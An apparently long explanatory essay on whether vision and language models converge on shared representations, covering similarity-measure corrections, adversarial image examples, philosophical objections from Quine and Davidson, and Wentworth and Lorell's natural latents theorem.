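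Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. The researchers then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. With $k$ set to 10, the language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks and 1 for perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

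Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. First, few representations are good enough for many different tasks, so networks that have to do more tasks have fewer options. The physics networks that needed fewer expressions for a spring after learning three more systems are a small example. Second, larger networks can represent more possible solutions, which makes them more likely to find the best one, if there is a single best one. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, and they think this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which would stop each large network from settling on a complicated solution of its own.

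They also gave a mathematical argument about what networks converge on. It uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose cups appear in one scene in ten, saucers in one in fifty, and both together in one in a hundred. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only one scene in five hundred. They appear together five times as often as they would by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log 5$. Some networks learn to arrange items so that the similarity between any two matches their PMI, apart from a constant. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, pictures and captions would have the same PMI values, and networks trained on either would learn the same arrangement.

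Real pictures and captions don't match up like this. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and, as a reviewer pointed out to Huh and colleagues, no picture can express a belief in freedom of speech. The researchers expected the amount of information that pictures and text share to limit how far networks could agree, and longer captions did raise the score.

In one example, they arranged colours by how often the colours occurred together. The layouts from photographs and from text both roughly matched CIELAB, the colour space based on human perception. But the photographs recorded colour in three channels designed for human eyes, so this agreement depends partly on human biology.

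### Correcting for size

A good measure of similarity should give two untrained networks a score of zero, because they have learned nothing in common, but several popular measures don't. This problem was the starting point for Maria Brbić's group at EPFL, according to the Swiss university's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced the problem to the size of the networks. A wide network represents each item with many numbers, and when there are few items, some patterns will match by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

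To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times. They found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and counted it as zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, if $\tau$ is 0.30, an original score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

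Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of test with 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once, so it reflects their overall layout. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and scores no longer increased systematically with size. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. This suggests that the networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

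Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods but not on a single overall layout. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbourhoods, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one.

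### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model may agree about which pictures are most alike just because there are so few to choose from. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will put those cars close together. With millions of pictures, the vision model may put a car closest to another one photographed from the same angle, while the language model may put the car's caption closest to a caption about a car of the same make and model.

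In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 original pictures and looking for their neighbours in larger collections. For one pair of models, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pictures, and the score at $k=1$ fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The scores in the larger collection are still thousands of times higher than chance, so the models still agree somewhat, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ between the two models.

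The difficulty of finding the same ten neighbours among millions doesn't fully explain the fall. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, that means counting 150,000 neighbours for every picture.

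Huh and colleagues reported that language models become more similar to vision models as they improve, but this trend didn't clearly continue in more recent models. In tests of 55 language models, the more recent ones stopped becoming more similar to vision models as their scores rose on questions about science, general knowledge and logic. The trend partly continued for scores on tests closer to plain text prediction.

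To test whether short captions explained the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write longer ones for another set of pictures. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On CKA, a measure dominated by the broadest differences between items, agreement between pictures and text reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. On a measure that takes the full order of similarities into account, it reached only 51–58%. They conclude that each kind of model represents fine differences consistently, but the two kinds organise them differently.

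Their results also revealed a flaw in the mutual nearest-neighbour score. When they gave each picture several captions, the score fell, partly because a caption's nearest neighbour could now be another description of the same picture. Some low scores may therefore result more from how the collection pairs pictures with text than from the models.

### How local is "local"?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, a fairly large neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is only agreement about broad categories. They don't consider it a different kind of similarity from the similarity in overall layout, which seemed to disappear.

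The two sets of results are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about how to describe them, but the larger collections support Koepke and colleagues' description. Among 15 million pictures, the match between a vision model's neighbourhoods and a language model's held up less well than the match between two vision models' neighbourhoods. It should have held up about equally well if vision and language models matched at every scale. Both kinds of model mostly group dogs with other dogs, but they differ in which dogs they place closest together.

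Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, are more sympathetic to the original hypothesis. They propose that each item has a small set of attributes and that a network has a direction for each attribute. The network represents an item as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise. Different networks share the attributes but may have different weights.

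The animals in the first table fit this account. A dog is canine and tame, a wolf is canine and wild, a cat is feline and tame, and a lion is feline and wild. Suppose the picture network gives the type of body a weight of 2 and tameness a weight of 1. If the directions are at right angles, the similarity between dog and wolf is $2\times2=4$, between dog and cat it is $1\times1=1$, and between dog and lion it is 0. If the text network has these weights swapped, dog and cat score 4 while dog and wolf score 1. The dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat in both networks, but in the opposite order.

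This would also explain why agreement falls in a huge collection, where thousands of pictures may share nearly all of the original's attributes. Which ten are nearest then depends mainly on the weights.

Bangachev and colleagues support their account by extracting attribute-like features from the networks. These features often matched across pictures and text better than the original representations did. The researchers also found that representations in language models and text-embedding models were more similar for common words than for rare ones, as expected if scarce data makes representations noisier. Training on more data may therefore reduce some of the remaining differences. Koepke and colleagues also mostly kept the vision model fixed, so improving both kinds of model together might increase the similarity further. But this defence supports only a weaker form of convergence, because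 networks that share a list of attributes but weight them differently do not fully share one model of reality.

### What 162 vision models have in common

A similarity score shows how much networks agree but not what they agree about. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similarly it represented each pair of photographs and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight. One might give high weights to pictures of food, for example, and another to pictures with a lot of red.

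The researchers then matched the dimensions of different models and gave each dimension a universality score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with every other model. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave a match of only about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of what was realistically possible.

People found the widely shared dimensions much easier to understand. Volunteers looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. They saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures at least partly by what the objects were, not only by colour or texture.

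The shared dimensions were also better at predicting human judgements. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in a brain area that two macaque monkeys use to recognise objects, with a correlation of 0.74. Monkeys have no words for cups or cars, so human language probably isn't the whole reason for the shared dimensions. But their eyes and brains are much like ours, so this result can't rule out that the dimensions depend on the body.

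Architecture, number of parameters, accuracy and amount of training data did not reliably explain why some models had more universal dimensions than others, though some of these comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. Among ten models that learned without labels, one family of training methods produced clearly higher scores, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction.

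A model's training task and training pictures did matter in extreme cases. Among networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with just over 0.10 for similar networks trained on varied objects. The common factor among most of the 162 models may be training on varied photographs of everyday things. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people built these models for tasks they find useful, so the models may represent only a small part of the possible ways to see.

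On average, removing a widely shared dimension from a model disrupted its pattern of similarities no more than removing one that few other models had. A vision model can therefore have a grouping that we recognise as "food" and also rely heavily on groupings that mean nothing to us.

### Similar questions, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) conclude that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but do not share a way of reasoning. They studied 16 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

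The models were also more similar on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). This is surprising if models become more similar by capturing reality. Mathematics was the exception (0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones), perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation.

Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is among the measures that can be inflated, and Usama and Chang found the same problem. Untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the agreement about inputs may therefore come from the networks' design rather than their training. The size of the later drop is also uncertain, because another comparison in the study gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Even a real drop wouldn't prove that the models reason differently, since the last layers also help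 predict the next word from each model's own vocabulary.

### Changes that people can't see

A network can label millions of ordinary photographs as people would and still have a different concept of what is in them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a network's label for a picture by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. In an example from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda, but after such a change it labelled the picture a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

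A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network scores "gibbon" by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by

$$150{,}528\times0.01\times0.007\approx10.5.$$

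Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but over such small distances they behave enough like this for the attack to work.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that many of these mistakes involve real patterns. They made tiny changes to pictures so that a network mislabelled them, for example calling a dog a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The new network recognised cats in unaltered photographs far better than chance, even though the pictures labelled "cat" in its training data looked to people like dogs and other things. The changes must have contained patterns that help to identify cats but that people don't notice. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others too, so networks seem to converge partly on concepts that people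 don't share.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that somewhat larger changes could also affect people's answers when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second. With more time to look, people have little trouble.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring networks closer to human vision in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). Partly inspired by the tiny movements of our eyes, they gave a network several versions of each picture at once, with different resolutions, random noise and small shifts. A change that fools the network at one resolution often fails at another, so an attacker has to find one that works at all of them. They also combined predictions from several layers, because an attack on the final layer often didn't affect earlier ones. They reported about 72% accuracy under attack on a standard test with ten categories, without training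 the network on attacked pictures. The changes needed to produce a new label also began to look to people like the thing the label named. These results suggested that much of the difference between human and machine vision came from how networks receive pictures.

A re-evaluation by Jie Zhang and colleagues later that year undermined this conclusion. An attacker usually finds a harmful change by working out how the network's output responds to each pixel. The random noise and the way the network combined its predictions had made this hard to calculate, so the standard attacks failed even though harmful changes still existed. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attacks and removed most of the reported robustness. The network may have learned some patterns that look more natural to people, but it hadn't acquired a concept as stable as ours.

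### What the similarities are about

Even if vision and language models agreed almost perfectly, philosophers would still question whether the models had discovered the structure of reality. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that it has nothing to do with Plato's forms, which are ideal objects that exist independently of the things we see. The measures of convergence compare only the relations between items, and the mathematics doesn't require such objects.

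The paper instead draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which the members of a category may resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature. On this reading, the arrangement that networks learn reflects how people currently use words and pictures. Cups are near saucers in that arrangement because people put cups on saucers, and if everyone stopped, new networks would gradually learn a different one. A structural realist, who expects successful theories to be right about relations, could accept that the measures are purely relational, but would still have to show that the relations come from the world independently of human habits.

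Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different difficulty, which is that similarity between networks doesn't determine what either of them represents. They start from a problem posed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose part of a network becomes active whenever it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. We want to say that the activity represents dogs and that the horse is a mistake. But the causes of the activity are equally consistent with it representing "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no mistake. A second network that responds in exactly the same way would be perfectly similar to the first, but that similarity wouldn't settle which of these the activity represents.

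One solution is to say that activity represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond correctly to dogs. Evolution can supply such functions in animals, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning to supply them too, so networks can have them. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what the rest of a network does with a representation, as researchers did when they swapped one number for another during an addition. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because training on photographs rewards any pattern that works for photographs, including faint ones people can't see. The function of a "cat" representation may therefore be to detect those patterns as well as cats.

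Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a good deal of structure, but distinguish this from four further claims: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents reality at the most fundamental level. They reject the last claim. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar neighbours, including words for serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. This is a good objection to the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues may not need that claim. A statistical model of whatever produces text could include people who tell stories about dragons, and a cup can be real without being fundamental.

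Ramidi and Scharp's point about where the data come from is harder to answer. Cameras record roughly the light that people can see, usually from about eye level. Compression removes details that people are unlikely to notice, and audio recordings cover the range of human hearing. The people who took the pictures and wrote the captions also share a planet, its gravity, and many of the same plants and animals. Vision and language models therefore receive different kinds of data about the same human surroundings. The convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict their agreement, since it holds that learners under similar pressures in similar environments form similar concepts. But the agreement can't show whether learners in a different environment would form the same concepts.

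Ramidi and Scharp suggest training separate models on images, sounds and descriptions from a simulated world, where researchers would know exactly which factors produced the data and could change them. They also suggest comparing models trained on human data to brain recordings and behaviour from other primates. A more demanding test would train a model on what a bat hears or a bee sees and check whether it learns the concept of a cup.

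## A theorem about when two minds must share a concept

Comparing networks can show that particular learners agree, but nobody can train every possible mind. A mathematical proof could cover minds nobody has built or met, as Dedekind's does for arithmetic. Any such proof has to deal with Quine's point that two minds can agree on every prediction and still have different concepts.

### Rabbits, ketches and yawls

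In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing at more rabbits won't help. The linguist could point to the ears and then the tail, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But this requires knowing which local word means "the same", and a linguist who translates that word as "belongs with" can still think that "gavagai" means a rabbit part. Quine concluded that conflicting translations can fit everything the speakers say and do.

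Quine made a related argument about science in 1975. Some rival theories differ only in their words. If someone swapped "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would contradict the old one on nearly every page, but we could reconcile them by swapping the words back. Quine thought there could also be rival theories that fit every possible observation equally well but that nobody could reconcile in this way. Standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's version of it may be the closest real example.

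Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that there is a limit to how different another mind's concepts could be. Suppose we hear that some creatures speak a language with concepts so unlike ours that we can't translate any of it. Davidson asked what reason we could have to think they were speaking at all. To treat their noises as sentences, we have to work out what they believe and want, which already involves translating what they say. He also rejected the reply that their language could fit the facts even if we can't translate it. He thought that fitting the facts just means being true, and he saw no way to understand truth in a language we can't translate at all.

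He allowed for smaller differences but thought they were hard to identify. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the rear mast. If a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, either he has misjudged the mast's position or he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can decide which only by assuming he is right about most other things.

Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise, and something can exist even if we can't recognise it. Thomas Nagel made this objection in 1986 by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand Maxwell's theory of light, but it would still be true, and other minds might be as far beyond us as we are beyond them. Davidson's test is also less relevant to a neural network, because we can check that its predictions are accurate and then examine its internal values without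 deciding whether it is speaking.

### Claims about the world and claims about minds

The natural abstraction hypothesis, set out by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021, proposes a reason why different minds might share concepts despite Quine's difficulty. It holds that the world supports a limited set of useful summaries and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. An abstraction keeps the information about a thing that is relevant "far away" from it and leaves out the rest. For example, the pull of Mars on a distant spacecraft depends almost entirely on the planet's total mass and the three coordinates of its centre, so the spacecraft's navigator needs only those four numbers and not the details of the planet's atoms.

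The statement in *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, contains three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. The second is that these simple summaries are the concepts humans typically use. The third is that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries. The page equates the summaries "exactly" with human concepts, but Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, says only that most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

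Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. There could be excellent summaries that most minds never need, and minds can share a grouping, such as the stars of the Plough, that isn't a summary of this kind.

### The same predictions from different hidden variables

The main contribution of *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is a theorem that gives conditions under which translation must be possible. The paper also points out that people manage to translate one another's words in practice, and that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out most of its possible meanings before hearing it. Quine had already explained this by an inborn sense of similarity, which another kind of mind might not have. The paper also cites Huh and colleagues' findings about similarities between networks, which look weaker after correction for network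 size.

The theorem is about latent variables, unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observed data. For example, two weather stations on opposite sides of a hill each report "wet" on half of all days and "dry" on the other half, and they agree on 82% of days. Alice explains the agreement with a latent variable, the weather over the hill, which each station independently reports correctly 90% of the time. Both stations are then right on 81% of days and both wrong on 1%, which accounts for the 82%.

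Bob's latent variable is instead the western station's report, and he believes that the eastern station gives the same report 82% of the time. Alice and Bob are a simple example of Quine's difficulty. They assign the same probability to every combination of reports, so no series of reports could show which of them is right, yet Bob can't work out the value of Alice's variable from his own. If the western station reports "wet", there is still a 10% chance that Alice's weather is dry.

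### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob both make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They also assume that each agent's latent variable fully explains why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. If $\Lambda$ is the latent variable and $\lambda$ is one of its values, this means that

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

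Mediation is the condition that, once you know $\lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives you no further information about $X_2$. Alice's weather satisfies it because the stations' errors are independent. Bob's variable satisfies it trivially, because once you know the western report, hearing it again adds nothing.

The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each observable reveal the latent variable by itself. There must be rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

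$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Alice's weather fails this condition because neither station is completely reliable. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Bob's variable is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, and fix Bob's at one of its values. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, because both give the value of Alice's variable. If Alice's variable takes some value with probability $p$, each rule gives that value with probability $p$, and exactly one of them does so with probability $2p(1-p)$. The rules never disagree, so $2p(1-p)$ must be zero. Then $p$ must be 0 or 1 for every value Alice's variable could take, which means that Bob's variable determines Alice's.

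If Alice uses a natural latent, Bob can work out its value from whatever latent variable he uses. If both use natural latents, each can work out the other's, so their variables differ only in how they label the values.

Alice needs redundancy to be sure of a translation without knowing anything more about how Bob thinks. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, as he did with the western weather station, and then Alice's variable must depend only on $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so her variable must depend only on $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

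### A gas and 2,000 coin flips

The temperature of a gas comes very close to meeting both conditions. Suppose a sealed container of air has settled to an even temperature, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed motions of the molecules in two small, well-separated regions. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, so anyone who knew their speeds could work out the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. They would get almost exactly the same answer from either region, which gives redundancy. There is also mediation, because molecules collide so chaotically that, once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about one region from the details of the other.

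Suppose Bob is an alien who has never thought of temperature but makes the same predictions about the gas as Alice. He might use a quantity that falls as the gas gets hotter, or keep track of every molecule in one region. Either way, we could work out temperature from what he uses. Similarly, eighteenth-century scientists thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, and their successors abandoned the fluid but kept temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could look for natural latents, since these would carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world and explains how those parts are related.

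Real examples meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has an approximate version. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the mediator falls short of perfect mediation, and each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin.

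The paper illustrates this with Carol, who has a coin that may be biased. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely and flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The median of each batch tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. The batches are independent once you know the bias, so the bias is a perfect mediator and $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. The median is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

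The bias leaves little uncertainty about the median because the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and in that case there is nearly a full bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The real figure is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's limit is safe but not very close.

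The median is redundant but mediates poorly, so it is not a natural latent. Knowing that heads came up more often doesn't tell you whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. The two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median captures less than one of them. The bias is closer to a natural latent, but only after rounding, because you can't distinguish a bias of 0.700 from one of 0.701 with 1,000 flips. The rounding must be coarse enough to keep the bias redundant but fine enough for it to mediate well.

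For the weather stations, the approximate theorem is almost useless. Each report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's weather, so the limit is 0.94 bits, only slightly less than the one bit of uncertainty she had to begin with.

### Where the guarantee stops

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact appears in both observables and accounts for everything that connects them. The weather reports contain no such fact, and neither does a room with a radiator at one end, at least if we look for a single temperature. Some biological kinds fit this condition better. In the forest with twenty species, where either half of an animal's features was enough to identify its species, the species is an exact natural latent between the two halves. It is less exact when populations are only partly separate, like those of giraffes.

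The looser cases may be less of an obstacle than they seem. A post introducing the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, explains that earlier work by the same researchers allowed the latent variable to be partly random, which weakened the guarantee. The researchers have since proved that whenever a natural latent of this kind exists, a stricter one does too.

Alice and Bob must also agree about how to divide the world into observables. Suppose someone flips three fair coins. Alice has two cameras, one showing coins 1 and 2 and the other showing coins 1 and 3. Her natural latent is coin 1, the only coin that both her cameras show. Bob has one camera showing coins 1 and 2 and another showing coins 2 and 3, so his natural latent is coin 2. Both know how all three coins landed, but coin 2 alone doesn't determine coin 1.

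This is Goodman's riddle again, except that we need a reason for our choice of parts instead of our choice of vocabulary. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts that are separate in space or time, which is sensible because physical influences travel from place to place. But the theorem doesn't require this division, and Eklund's aliens might not use it.

Real minds also never make exactly the same predictions. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell found that an earlier version of their guarantee could fail if the agents' predictions differed even slightly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a similar problem for models that have hidden states, receive actions and produce observations. For example, one model might alternate between producing 0 and 1 using two hidden states, while another does the same using four. Merging the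 four states in pairs turns the larger model into the smaller one.

Cifuentes shows that for models of the most general kind, some simple behaviours have several implementations that can't be matched to one another even approximately. But for two more restricted kinds, under certain conditions, the smallest models of nearly identical behaviour have nearly identical structure. The first kind is predictive models, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The second is linear models, in which the states are points in a space and each step is a linear transformation. Earlier experiments have found signs of predictive models inside neural networks. Cifuentes suspects that networks are more likely to form linear ones, but nobody has yet looked for those.

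Even a perfect translation doesn't guarantee that Bob uses the concept himself. If he tracks every molecule in one region of a gas, we can calculate the temperature from what he knows, but he may never calculate it. The calculation might also be impractical, since the theorem would count the temperature as translatable even if Bob stored it in encrypted form.

Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible reasons, which aren't part of the proof, to expect many minds to use natural latents anyway. A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator, so a mind with limited capacity would save effort by using it to predict one thing from another. It also contains everything that both observables reveal, so it suits a mind that must cope with losing one source of information.

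### Changing the learner

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that similarities between learners explain almost all of the agreement between their concepts. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept of blue. Someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one, and a tarantula couldn't form the concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

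Differences in senses, surroundings and brainpower explain these examples, so Harwood designed a game to isolate two other influences. The player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white, and can change the colour of the square under the cursor. The player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half.

A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly without the concept of a top half, using 36 separate instructions, one for each square. A program that had to be short would probably use the two halves, because they replace 36 instructions with a few. If only the goal changed, so that the player scored for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle, a short program would need the concepts "edge" and "middle" rather than "top half". The two short programs would have different concepts even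 though the grid and the limit on length were the same.

Harwood therefore offers to take any abstraction and design a mind that lacks it. One could defend the hypothesis by claiming only that minds converge if they have similar senses, environments, pressures and goals. But each added condition brings the hypothesis closer to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

This argument shows that each condition can matter, but not how much it usually matters. A mind designed to lack a concept may be very unusual. Alex Altair, who discussed the idea with Harwood, suggested measuring how much a learner's concepts change when its goal changes. If small changes to the goal barely affect the concepts, and only enormous changes replace most of them, the concepts would be natural in a useful sense even though exceptions exist.

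### The reply from capability

One commenter on Harwood's essay defended the hypothesis but gave up some of the claims Harwood had attacked. The commenter agreed that the learners need to share most of their environment, but argued that they can have different senses and goals if they are capable enough and their goals and training reward general ability. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as our science improved. Weaker learners may use different selections from the same stock of concepts, and the commenter expected these selections to overlap more as the learners become more capable.

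On this view, a capable mind must use natural abstractions to reason correctly unless it can do an enormous amount of computation, such as simulating everything at the level of individual particles. This resembles Minsky's argument that minds with limited resources will find the same simple processes.

Another commenter adapted the grid game so that both programs play on the same board. A program whose goal depends on the top and bottom halves now has to predict an opponent whose goal depends on the edge and the middle, so it needs all four concepts. The concepts still come from the players' goals, but each player's goal is now part of the other's environment. This may be how most people acquire concepts they don't need for their own goals. For example, someone who never gambles may still need to understand odds to predict what a gambler will do.

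Harwood had asked for a proof that successful agents must use certain abstractions. Nayebi (2026) describes such a result in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*. It treats prediction as betting. Suppose the sky looks the same at noon after two equally common kinds of morning, but rain follows one kind 90% of the time and the other only 10%. An agent that remembers the morning can win 90% of its bets, while one that forgets wins only 50%. An agent that wins at least 86% overall can therefore confuse the two kinds of morning in at most one case in ten. We can learn this about its memory from its results alone.

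This only partly supports the commenter's reply. An agent has to keep the distinctions that its tasks test, but as Nayebi says, no theorem can show that it must keep any others. A thermostat does its job without predicting anything. An agent that scores points only for the edge and the middle can ignore the top half, as Harwood claimed. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, there is an exact translation between their internal states, though the translation may be extremely complicated.

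The remaining question is how much the tasks of different capable minds would have in common. Finding food, avoiding predators and getting home all require a creature to keep track of danger, so it is hard to imagine a capable animal without a concept of danger. It is much less clear that every capable mind would need the concept of a cup.

The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can describe any learner that fails to converge as not capable enough. Superhuman Go programs lacked a reliable concept of a living group, but defenders could discount them because they only play Go. The commenter says the hypothesis would be refuted if generally capable systems with different goals and pressures failed to converge. But today's most general systems learned largely from human writing, so their agreement with us is weak evidence either way.

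### Sharks, dolphins and squid

In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, proposes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's. Kulveit compares concepts to the shapes of animals. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast through water. Squid also hunt in the sea but look quite different, because the shape that sharks and dolphins share depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once.

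According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, concepts that learners share because of similar pressures and environments may diverge when those conditions change. Some pressures are nearly universal, because every physical mind has limited energy and memory and benefits from short descriptions. A complete account of the atoms in an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers, but treating the apple as a single object reduces this to a few, such as its position and speed. Kulveit therefore expects aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and something like the concept of an object. Aliens of about our size, living in similar surroundings, would probably also have concepts of liquids, containers and tools, but they would need to study Earth to acquire "chair" or "money".

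The three positions differ mainly in what they require two learners to have in common.

| What two learners need in common | If concepts are natural | If concepts are convergent | If the likeness of learners does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | mostly the same | similar | similar |
| Senses | not needed by capable learners | similar for many concepts | similar |
| Pressures and limits | only a need for general ability | similar | similar |
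| Goals | not needed | similar tasks | similar |

Kulveit's main evidence is that small changes to an image can make a network mislabel it, which shows how fragile the network's agreement with people can be. Kulveit also cites Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attempt to bring networks closer to human vision as a sign that convergence depends on a network's design, but a re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues leaves that evidence weak.

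Commenters questioned whether the convergent and natural hypotheses are different. One asked how a concept that reflects the world could differ from a concept that many learners use under the same pressures. The comparison with evolution raises this question, since bats and birds both evolved wings because of how air behaves. The same commenter argued that the important pressures, to predict well and use few resources, apply to almost every mind. If so, a concept that depends only on those pressures would be natural in any sense that matters.

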